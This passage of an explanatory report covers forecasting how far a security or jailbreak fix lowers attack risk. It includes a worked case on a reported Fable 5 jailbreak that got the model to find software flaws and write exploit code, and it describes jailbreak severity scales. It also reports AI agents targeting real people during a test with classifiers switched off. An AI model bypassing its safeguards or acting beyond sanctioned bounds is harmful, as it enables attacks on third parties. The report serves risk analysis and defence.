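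The third measure, LEV, estimates the probability that attackers have already exploited a flaw, whether or not anyone has confirmed it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) introduced it in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025), which warns that EPSS has known inaccuracies and that KEV lists may be incomplete. LEV combines a flaw's past EPSS scores much as the retry formula combines attempts. If the scores for three successive 30-day periods were 10%, 20% and 30%, the result would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. NIST published no performance figures with the measure and said it needed industry's help to measure how well LEV performs.

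| Measure | What it covers | Published performance |
|---|---|---|
| EPSS | Probability of exploitation in the next 30 days | 0.633 for ranking, where 1 is perfect |
| KEV | Confirmed exploitation in the past | None, and it has known gaps |
| LEV | Probability of exploitation in the past | None in NIST's paper |

EPSS scores tend to be too low for flaws that attackers have already exploited, according to CyberMaterial's report on NIST's paper. The LiteLLM flaw may be an example. CraftedSignal's *LiteLLM Authenticated Command Injection via MCP stdio Test Endpoints (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) reports that the flaw is listed in KEV and has an EPSS score of 60.78%, which seems low for a flaw with a public exploit and confirmed attacks.

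Even a correct score can mislead someone forecasting an attack on one company. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that half of all exploited flaws never reach more than 0.02% of organisations, and fewer than 5% reach more than 10%.

None of the three measures adjusts for an incomplete fix, because each applies to a flaw's catalogue entry and has no separate figure for patched systems. An EPSS score can stay high after a perfect patch because attackers still exploit unpatched systems, so a high score doesn't show that the patch failed. No fix can lower a LEV score, because it estimates the probability that the flaw has already been exploited. Evidence about a bypass may also be recorded under a separate entry, as with ToolShell's variants.

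A forecaster can still use EPSS as a rough guide to the attack rate on unpatched systems, then estimate *a* from surveys like TrendAI's and *e* from tests of the patch. For jailbreaks, the forecaster lacks even that rough guide, because EPSS and KEV cover only flaws listed in the software catalogue.

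## Why people treat a partial fix as a full one

The wording of an announcement can mislead even a forecaster who can do the calculations in the earlier sections. Psychologists have found that people prefer a measure that removes one danger completely to one that lowers several dangers by the same total amount. They have also found that people greatly undervalue partial protection.

### The vaccine experiment

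*Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) reports an experiment in which college students read one of two descriptions of a vaccine. In one, a disease would strike 20% of the population, and the vaccine protected half of the people who received it. In the other, the disease had two strains that would each strike 10% of the population, and nobody would catch both. The vaccine gave complete protection against one strain and none against the other.

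Both vaccines lower a person's risk from 20% to 10%. But 57% of the students who read about two strains said they would get vaccinated, compared with 40% of those who read the other version. Slovic and colleagues don't give the sample size in this account, so the margin of error is unknown. If each group had 100 students, for example, the true gap could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percentage points.

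People tend to treat protection that is certain for only one part of a problem as if it covered the whole problem. This effect is called pseudocertainty.

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, had already found the effect with bets. They gave each of three groups of students a different choice, and one participant in ten played for real money.

| Choice | Students | Preferred the $30 option | Preferred the $45 option |
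|---|---|---|---|
| $30 for certain, or an 80% chance of $45 | 77 | 78% | 22% |
| A 25% chance of reaching a second stage, which offers $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45 | 85 | 74% | 26% |
| A 25% chance of $30, or a 20% chance of $45 | 81 | 42% | 58% |

Students in the second group had to choose before they knew whether they would reach the second stage. Their choice was identical to the third group's, because 80% of 25% is 20%. Yet they answered almost exactly like the first group, as if the $30 were certain, although they had only a 25% chance of reaching the second stage.

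Tversky and Kahneman explain the appeal of certainty with prospect theory, their account of how people make risky choices. In this theory, people give small probabilities too much weight. Suppose someone treats a 10% risk as if it were 19% and a 20% risk as if it were 26% (invented figures). Cutting the risk from 20% to 10% then feels like a drop of 7 points, while cutting it from 10% to zero feels like a drop of 19.

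People will even accept more total harm to eliminate one risk. In 1993, Jonathan Baron, Rajeev Gowda and Howard Kunreuther asked people to rank plans for cleaning up two waste sites, one causing eight cases of cancer a year and the other four. Two of the plans would each prevent six cases. The third would prevent only five but eliminate every case at the second site, and 42% of respondents ranked it above at least one of the plans that prevented six.

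All of these experiments measured what people preferred, so they are only indirect evidence that people will misjudge the probability of an attack. A student could have known that both vaccines left a 10% risk and still have preferred one of them.

### "This technique is blocked"

The notice "this technique is blocked" describes complete protection against one method of attack. Suppose two techniques account for equal shares of the successful attacks on a system, and the probability of an attack is 50% (invented figures). One developer announces that the first technique no longer works. Another developer, with an identical system, announces an update that stops half of all attacks. If attackers don't change their methods, both fixes halve the attack rate, and both forecasts should fall to 29%. A reader who thinks only about the blocked technique may put the forecast for the first system close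 to zero.

The vaccine comparison overstates the first fix's effect because attackers, unlike viruses, can switch to another technique when one is blocked. If they then achieve half as many successes with the second technique as they had with the first, the fix lowers the attack rate by only 25%, and the forecast should be 41%. A fix can therefore be the weaker of the two even if its notice is more reassuring.

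Notices also leave out some attack routes, and people are bad at spotting what is missing. In an earlier study, the same three researchers showed people a diagram of what could stop a car from starting. People judged the diagram about as complete when half of the causes were missing as when all were included. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did little better. This result is more relevant to forecasting than the vaccine experiment, because the participants were judging a fact. A forecaster can guard against the error by listing the possible routes before reading which ones the developer has closed.

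People can also overlook a very small remaining risk. *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2009) points to evidence that people ignore extremely unlikely events and treat extremely likely ones as certain. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people give small probabilities too much weight, so a risk of 1 in 1,000 might seem either alarming or negligible, depending on the person and how the risk is presented.

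Stating a small risk over a longer period helps people take it seriously. A flood with a 1% chance of happening in any year has a 22% chance of happening at least once in 25 years. Slovic and colleagues found that people responded more favourably to seat belts when they considered the 1% chance of dying over a lifetime of driving than when they considered the chance of dying on one trip, which is about 1 in 3.5 million. The equivalent for a jailbreak is to state the chance of success per campaign instead of per prompt.

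### Giving a real fix no credit

The opposite mistake is to conclude that the fix changed nothing because some attacks still work. Research on insurance shows that people can value nearly complete protection much less than full protection. In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky introduced probabilistic insurance, a policy that might not pay after a loss. People disliked it, although the standard theory of rational choice implied that they should prefer it at a suitably reduced price. Their version refunded the premium whenever the insurer didn't pay, which wouldn't happen if a real insurer failed.

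*Probabilistic Insurance* (Wakker, Thaler and Tversky, 1997) tested a version without the refund. Students imagined owning a house worth $125,000 with a 1 in 200 chance of catching fire each year. They stated the most they would pay for full cover, and then for a policy with a 1% chance of not paying out. After a fire, the insurer would draw a two-digit number and pay nothing if it matched the last two digits of the owner's social security number.

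| Respondents | What they insured | Full cover | Cover with a 1% chance of no payment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 students | A $125,000 house | $700 | $500 | 29% |
| The same students | A $250,000 house | $1,300 | $900 | 31% |
| 144 students | A car | $100 | $70 | 30% |
| 75 money managers | An international investment | $1,000 | $750 | 25% |

The prices are medians, except for the prices of full cover in the last two surveys, which the researchers set. For the first house, the chance of a fire that the insurer refuses to cover is 1 in 20,000 a year and the expected loss is $6.25, but the students wanted $200 off.

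Ordinary caution about large losses can't explain this. Wakker and colleagues calculated how much less a cautious but consistent buyer would pay under 20 different assumptions about how much a large loss hurts, and the largest reduction was 1.4%. They concede that surveys about imaginary policies have obvious limitations, but other researchers have since found the same aversion in experiments, where some participants refused to buy any policy with a risk of default.

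Some people see a filter that stops 99% of successful attacks and think mainly about the other 1%. If the filter is that effective against every route of attack, a 50% forecast of a successful attack should fall to 0.7%. Leaving the forecast at 50% because the system "can still be broken" is as large an error as assuming that a narrow fix has ended all attacks.

The mistake often comes from confusing whether an attack can happen with how likely it is. A researcher who demonstrates a bypass shows that an attack is possible, but its probability also depends on whether anyone hostile finds the bypass, wants to use it and avoids detection. In the earlier example of testers and outsiders, there was a 95% chance that a universal jailbreak remained, but only a 19% chance that a hostile group would have one by the deadline.

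Vivid examples make it harder to distinguish what is possible from what is probable. People often judge how common something is by how easily they can recall or imagine it, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In research that Slovic and colleagues describe, people judged that accidents killed as many Americans as diseases did, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. They also thought homicide killed more people than diabetes. Slovic and colleagues argue that the memorable dangers of nuclear power similarly lead people to confuse the possible with the probable. A screenshot of a successful jailbreak probably has the same effect, since people rarely post the attempts that failed.

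Some of the alarm is justified, however. People take an accident more seriously when they see it as a warning of more to come. This is reasonable if the accident would be unlikely in a safe system. Similarly, an early jailbreak can be good evidence of many more weaknesses.

People make a related error with percentages. In the main trials of the Pfizer and Moderna Covid vaccines, efficacy was about 95% and 94%, which means that vaccinated participants were that much less likely to catch the disease than unvaccinated ones. Fewer than 0.1% of the vaccinated participants caught it during the trials, and most of the unvaccinated ones also stayed healthy. Some journalists mistakenly took figures like these to mean that about 5% of vaccinated people would catch the disease.

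After a fix that stops 95% of successful attacks, the chance of a successful attack still depends on what it was before. If it was 10%, it should fall to about 0.5%, and if it was 99%, it should fall to about 21%. A reader who takes the remaining 5% as the new forecast will overestimate the risk in the first case and underestimate it in the second.

### Updating too little

People can also recognise sound evidence and still revise their estimates too little. In the 1960s, the psychologist Ward Edwards studied this with bags of poker chips. One bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. Someone picks a bag by tossing a coin and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. The participant then estimates how likely it is that the chips came from the mostly red bag.

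Each red chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from the mostly red bag as from the other, and each blue chip cancels one red. The four extra reds give a Bayes factor of (7/3)⁴, or about 30, and a probability of 97%. A typical participant answered between 70% and 80%, and 75% corresponds to a Bayes factor of only 3. Edwards called this underreaction conservatism.

The coverage example can show how conservatism affects a forecast. In that example, a 50% forecast fell to 25% after a class-level fix and to 48% after an example-level fix. Suppose a forecaster thinks the two kinds of fix are equally likely and then sees evidence with a Bayes factor of 30.

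| What the evidence favours | Forecast before the evidence | Correct forecast | Forecast by someone as conservative as Edwards's participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A class-level fix | 37% | 26% | 31% |
| An example-level fix | 37% | 47% | 42% |

Unlike pessimism, conservatism makes the forecast too high after good news and too low after bad news, so a forecaster can't correct for it by leaning towards optimism.

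People have good reason to revise their probabilities cautiously outside the laboratory. Edwards's participants knew exactly what was in each bag, and every draw was independent, while evidence about a fix often comes from the company that made it, and several news reports may repeat one claim. These problems justify a smaller Bayes factor, but a forecaster who has already used one shouldn't discount the evidence again. People also don't always revise too little. In other experiments, they gave striking evidence too much weight and neglected how common the thing was to begin with.

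Strong opinions make the problem worse. Slovic and colleagues note that people whose minds are made up tend to accept evidence that agrees with them and dismiss the rest as unreliable or unrepresentative. For example, someone who trusts a developer can dismiss a working bypass as something that only works in a lab, while a person who distrusts the developer can dismiss even a careful independent retest as publicity.

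The calculation mistakes in earlier sections also bias estimates in both directions. The inversion error and treating repeated attempts as independent usually make a fix look worse than it is, while reading too much into a clean test makes it look better.

### Do trained forecasters do better?

Professional experience only partly protects people from these errors. The mechanics missed the gaps in the diagram, and the money managers demanded a 25% discount for a 1% risk. But neither group had training in forecasting.

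The closest study of forecasters and AI safeguards concerns biological weapons. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, first with no conditions and then under various assumptions about AI and safeguards.

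| Assumption | Median expert forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on orders of genetic material | 0.4% |

The right comparison for the 0.4% is the 1.25% above it, because the 1.5% is for a different scenario. On these medians, the safeguards remove about 89% of the added risk. The experts as a group didn't dismiss the safeguards, but they didn't treat them as complete either, since the forecast stayed a third above the baseline.

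The study can't show whether that reduction was the right size. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the safeguards included keeping leading models closed and protected against jailbreaks, and having major economies require companies that make synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. The 0.4% reflects all these safeguards together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a jailbreak fix. It also depends on how well the experts imagined the safeguards would work. Any expert who imagined models that nobody could jailbreak was forecasting the effect of a full fix, but testers have kept finding jailbreaks in protected models.

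These are conditional judgements that nobody has checked against outcomes. If no such epidemic has occurred by the end of 2028, that will barely help distinguish a true risk of 0.3% from one of 1.5%. A year without an epidemic would be 99.7% likely in the first case and 98.5% likely in the second, a Bayes factor of only 1.01.

Most participants in the study thought AI wouldn't match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

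A later study found an error in the other direction. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Some had only the internet, while others could also use AI models. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the share of novices who would complete all three main tasks. The group included superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions.

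| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest, but they too expected AI to double the success rate, and the trial found no significant difference. Skill at forecasting seems to have helped somewhat, at least in predicting the trial, though the groups of forecasters were small and the differences between their forecasts weren't statistically significant. Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would pass a written test and overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory.

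Parry and colleagues then told the participants the results and asked again about the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

This may be conservatism. In the second survey, the median forecast was 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI succeeded in a future trial, and 0.7% if 25% did. If the same proportion applied to the actual result, about 5% instead of the expected 27%, the forecast should have fallen from 0.3% to about 0.13%. The comparison is rough because the future trial would use newer models. The forecasters also had good reason not to change their forecast in proportion to the trial result, since a major outbreak could start with a laboratory accident or with skilled people who don't need AI.

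The trial tested AI's usefulness rather than a safeguard, so it shows only how forecasters respond to reassuring evidence in general. Neither study described the same fix to forecasters in two ways, as Slovic and colleagues did with the vaccine. Such an experiment would show whether training protects forecasters against pseudocertainty.

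## A worked revision: the Claude Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 and suspended it three days later, after the US government learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. The model returned on July 1 with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. How much that figure should change a forecast depends almost entirely on which question is being forecast.

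### From the release to the export controls

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Because Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 has strong safeguards so that the public can use it. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, got past those safeguards and had Fable 5 identify several software flaws. It also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

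Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of June 11, and that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government then gave the company 90 minutes to do so, without explaining the threat. At about 5:30 p.m., the White House sent a letter imposing export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

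### How serious was the jailbreak?

Unnamed sources giving the government's side told Axios that Amazon had reached parts of Mythos that posed a national security threat. An administration official said other models did not pose such a threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Another source blamed a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the government would not have acted if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. Some alarm was reasonable on June 12, because officials had evidence of a bypass in a very capable model and little time to find out how much more it could do.

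Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed nothing unique to Fable 5. In its tests, weaker models such as Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8 could also find the flaws described in Amazon's report. All eight models it tried on the one exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. These tests are good evidence that weaker models could have produced Amazon's results, but weaker evidence about the most that the technique could have enabled Fable 5 to do. Measuring that would require tests on flaws that the weaker models can't find.

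Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request. In her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied with a request that defenders make every day. Turning its answers into working test scripts then took several manual steps. She concludes that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at repairing code. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for flaws.

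Moussouris said Anthropic was not paying her, according to a report in The Atlantic that Willison (2026) quotes. But Anthropic chose her, and she had opposed broad export controls on security tools for years. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter that also called for an end to the controls. By her account, the colleagues who signed it with her hadn't read Amazon's paper, so their signatures, though strong evidence of professional opinion of AI models, are very weak evidence about this technique.

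Anthropic had an interest in showing that the jailbreak was minor and the fix effective. It ran the comparison with other models itself, and it published its own 99% figure without giving the number of attempts or defining a "case". Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has less reason to favor the product, but Anthropic's post gives no figures from CAISI's tests.

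The end of the export controls is only weak evidence that the technical risk fell. Willison quotes an earlier report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the dispute might simply come down to an "attitude fix".

### What the new classifier covers

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. It deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which creates a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer a request within that margin, while a narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a particular dangerous behaviour. Universal jailbreaks concern Anthropic most. Anthropic considers every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by June 30 to be minor.

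The new classifier targets the behaviour described in Amazon's report, so it is probably a family-level fix that also stops many variants. But it flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, as Moussouris had warned any fix would.

When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets an answer from Opus 4.8, which is one of the models that could find the same flaws and reproduce the exploit. Someone who wants only what Amazon's researchers obtained may therefore still get it, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request. So the fix matters mainly if the technique could have gotten something more dangerous from Fable 5.

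### Four forecasts for July 1, 2026

A forecaster could have asked these four questions on the day Fable 5 returned:

- **Technique:** Will a single attempt with the reported technique get the same kind of help from Fable 5 that Amazon got?
- **Universal jailbreak:** Will someone demonstrate a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by December 31, with confirmation from Anthropic or an independent tester?
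- **Fable 5 attack:** Will misuse of Fable 5 contribute to a cyberattack that does at least $100 million of damage by December 31?
- **Any-model attack:** Will misuse of any leading AI model, including Fable 5, contribute to such an attack by then?

The table shows how each forecast changes step by step. The inputs are illustrative except for the 99% figure. The starting forecast for the technique is for the day before the fix. The other three starting forecasts are those of someone who hasn't heard of Amazon's report or the fix, and who expects Fable 5 to be available and the rate of attacks or discoveries to stay constant.

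| After adjusting for | Technique | Universal jailbreak | Fable 5 attack | Any-model attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 95% | 50% | 2.0% | 30.0% |
| Coverage | 1% | 49% | 1.9% | 29.9% |
| Displacement | 1% | 50% | 1.9% | 30.0% |
| Undiscovered flaws | 1% | 56% | 2.5% | 30.0% |
| Tests | 3% | 39% | 1.8% | 30.0% |
| Time | 3% | 45% | 2.1% | 37% |
| Range | 1–10% | 25–67% | 0.5–6% | 19–59% |

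**Coverage.** Blocking 99% of attempts lowers the technique forecast from 95% to about 1%. For the other questions, suppose the classifier blocks 70% of attacks that use the technique or a variant of it. If 5% of the universal jailbreaks that people would otherwise find depend on the technique or a variant, the rate of universal jailbreaks falls by 3.5%. If 10% of serious attacks through Fable 5 depend on them, the rate of those attacks falls by 7%. Attacks through Fable 5 make up about 6% of expected attacks across all models, so the overall rate falls by about 0.4%.

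**Displacement.** Researchers who find one technique blocked will usually try another, so *d* · *r* is 0.8 for the universal jailbreak. It is 0.5 for the Fable 5 attack, because only attackers who find another way into Fable 5 count. It is 0.9 for the any-model attack, because attackers who switch to another model, such as Kimi, also count.

**Undiscovered flaws.** Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak within days of the release, but it is unclear when they started work, so the time they took is a poor guide to how many weaknesses remain. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 11 jailbreaks already known to the security company 0DIN worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. All three counts are the company's own, and the suspension cut its testing of Fable 5 short. A minor jailbreak was likely however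 strong the safeguards were, so the Bayes factor is only 1.3 for the universal jailbreak and the Fable 5 attack. It is 1 for the any-model attack because other models' weaknesses were already well known.

**Tests.** Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by June 30. The public had been able to look for only three days, but expert testers had also been trying, and CAISI viewed the safeguards favourably. This evidence gets a Bayes factor of 0.5 for the universal jailbreak and 0.7 for the Fable 5 attack, which might need only a narrow jailbreak. The technique forecast rises from 1% to 3% because Anthropic's figure may not hold in real use, with a 5% chance that the classifier blocks only half of attempts.

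The technique question concerns a single day, so its estimate needs no adjustment for time. Over six months, attack methods improve and Anthropic's new reporting programme gives researchers a reason to look for jailbreaks, but Anthropic can also keep improving its classifiers. On balance, the rates for the universal jailbreak and the Fable 5 attack rise by 20%. The any-model rate rises by 30% because attackers will have access to more capable models by December, some of them open-weight.

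The ranges for the last three questions come from varying only the starting forecasts, from 30% to 70% for the universal jailbreak, 0.5% to 6% for the Fable 5 attack, and 15% to 50% for the any-model attack. The range for the technique goes from 1%, if Anthropic's figure is right, to 10%, if there is a 20% chance that the classifier blocks only half of attempts.

### Which inputs matter most

The 99% figure nearly settles the technique question for a single attempt. If the question is whether the technique will work at least once in 100 independent attempts, a 1% success rate gives a forecast of 63%. Anthropic adds that the few answers that still get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, so whoever writes the question also has to specify whether such answers count as successes.

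For the universal jailbreak, the starting forecast and the tests matter most. A forecaster who gave the tests no weight would end at 63% instead of 45%. Raising the classifier's coverage of the technique from 0% to 100% would lower the final forecast by less than half a percentage point.

The Fable 5 attack forecast depends mainly on its starting value, which depends on how many capable attackers want to use the model and how much more it could help them than the alternatives. The any-model forecast depends on its starting value and how quickly the rate grows, and the fix lowers it by about 0.01 percentage points.

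The same inputs show what the government and Anthropic disagreed about. If the Fable 5 attack has a 2% chance and 90% of those attacks would also succeed through other models, keeping Fable 5 off the market lowers the any-model forecast from 30% to 29.9%. If Fable 5 instead gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere, so that the chance of a Fable 5 attack is 15% and only 10% of those attacks would succeed without it, keeping it off the market lowers the forecast from 30% to 19%. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models supports the first view for the flaws in Amazon's report, but not necessarily for everything a jailbroken Fable 5 could do.

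### What happened by December

Amazon's technique is the only jailbreak from the model's first week that Anthropic is known to have confirmed. A researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator also claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards that week. Anthropic replied that the material he posted gave no meaningful help with sophisticated attacks, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, which also says the available record did not show a confirmed universal jailbreak. On June 15, the Japanese technology site @IT found no confirmed evidence that anyone had used the model in a real attack (*Claude Fable 5が早速脱獄される ある研究者が検証結果を公開*, 2026).

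In late July, FAR.AI reported that its search found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*). A forecaster who started at 45% on July 1 should have come down to about 39% by then because a month had passed. If the search had a 30% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in cases where one would otherwise appear by December, its failure lowers the forecast to 31%.

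Other evidence from the summer bears mainly on the any-model forecast. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, and says that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. Both reports support a starting forecast well above zero, although neither shows that a jailbreak contributed to an attack costing $100 million.

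An incident at the UK AI Security Institute should not count towards any of the four forecasts. ETV Bharat's *UK AI Safety Body Finds OpenAI, Anthropic Agents Breached Security Rules* (2026) reports that AI agents, mostly running Mythos 5, targeted real people and organisations during a test in July. The testers had deliberately switched off the cyber classifiers, so no jailbreak was involved. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

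The model also changed. Anthropic adjusted its biology classifier in August, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the security firm Gray Swan was testing Fable 5.2 by early December. A forecasting question written in July needs a rule for whether a jailbreak of Fable 5.2 would count.

Public reports up to early December neither confirm nor rule out a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or a serious attack that used the model. How reassuring this lack of confirmation is depends on the kind of jailbreak. As Barton-Cooper and Gleave explain, Anthropic's bounty programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks forbids participants to reveal their findings without permission, even after a fix. A universal jailbreak in biology could therefore exist without the public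 hearing of it. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks lets researchers publish once they have agreed the timing, so a lack of reports there is somewhat more reassuring.

It takes many questions to tell good forecasters from lucky ones, so even a clear answer on December 31 would be weak evidence about whether the July forecasts were good. If no universal jailbreak appears, a forecaster who said 45% will have given that outcome a 55% chance, and the result would favour someone who said 20% by a Bayes factor of only about 1.5. For the Fable 5 attack forecasts, no attack by the end of the year would favour 2% over 6% by a factor of just 1.04.

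### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

In June, neither Anthropic nor the government had an agreed way to say how serious the jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level comes from the sum of four scores:

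- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique

Reviewers can raise the resulting level, for example if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Amazon's technique would get that rating if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything it unlocked.

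The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of a similar scale in November. Kumari's *Explained* lists four factors, each scored from zero to three: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the scale groups these factors under severity and likelihood, then combines the two into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain limits how high or low that rating can go. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the scale before then.

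Developers still do most of the scoring. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support a common scale but argue that companies have a reason to understate the severity of their own models' jailbreaks. They want an independent body to grade the jailbreaks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has experience with the problem and a professional interest in outside testing.

### Why severity is not probability

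A severity rating describes a single jailbreak, not the probability of an attack within a given period. Even the Forum's "likelihood" scores cover only how easy a jailbreak is to find and use. They leave out how many people want to carry out an attack, whether defenders would catch them and how long a period the forecast covers.

Two jailbreaks can have the same total score but very different chances of leading to an attack next month. Suppose both score 2 for capability gain and 1 for ease of deployment. One works for many kinds of attack (3), but only a trusted researcher knows it (0). The other works on a single target (0), but anyone can look it up (3). Both total 6, but attackers could use the public one today, while the secret one poses little immediate risk unless it leaks or someone else discovers it.

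Severity can also fall while the probability of an attack rises. Both scales measure capability gain against the tools available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of a model jailbroken into finding Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have rated as severe before anyone else could find the flaw, but today it would get CJS-0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Similarly, if a freely available model learns to do what previously only a jailbroken Fable 5 could do, the Fable 5 jailbreak's score drops to zero. More people can then carry out the attack, so the any-model forecast should go up.

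The four scores are more useful to a forecaster than their total because each one helps estimate an input in the earlier formulas.

| Score | What a high score suggests for the forecast |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers who lose the jailbreak will do worse elsewhere, so *r* is low and a fix prevents more attacks |
| Breadth | The jailbreak can serve many kinds of attack, so the share *s* that depends on it may be large |
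| Ease of weaponization | Each attempt costs less or succeeds more often |
| Discoverability | More attackers know the technique, so the attack rate before a fix is higher |
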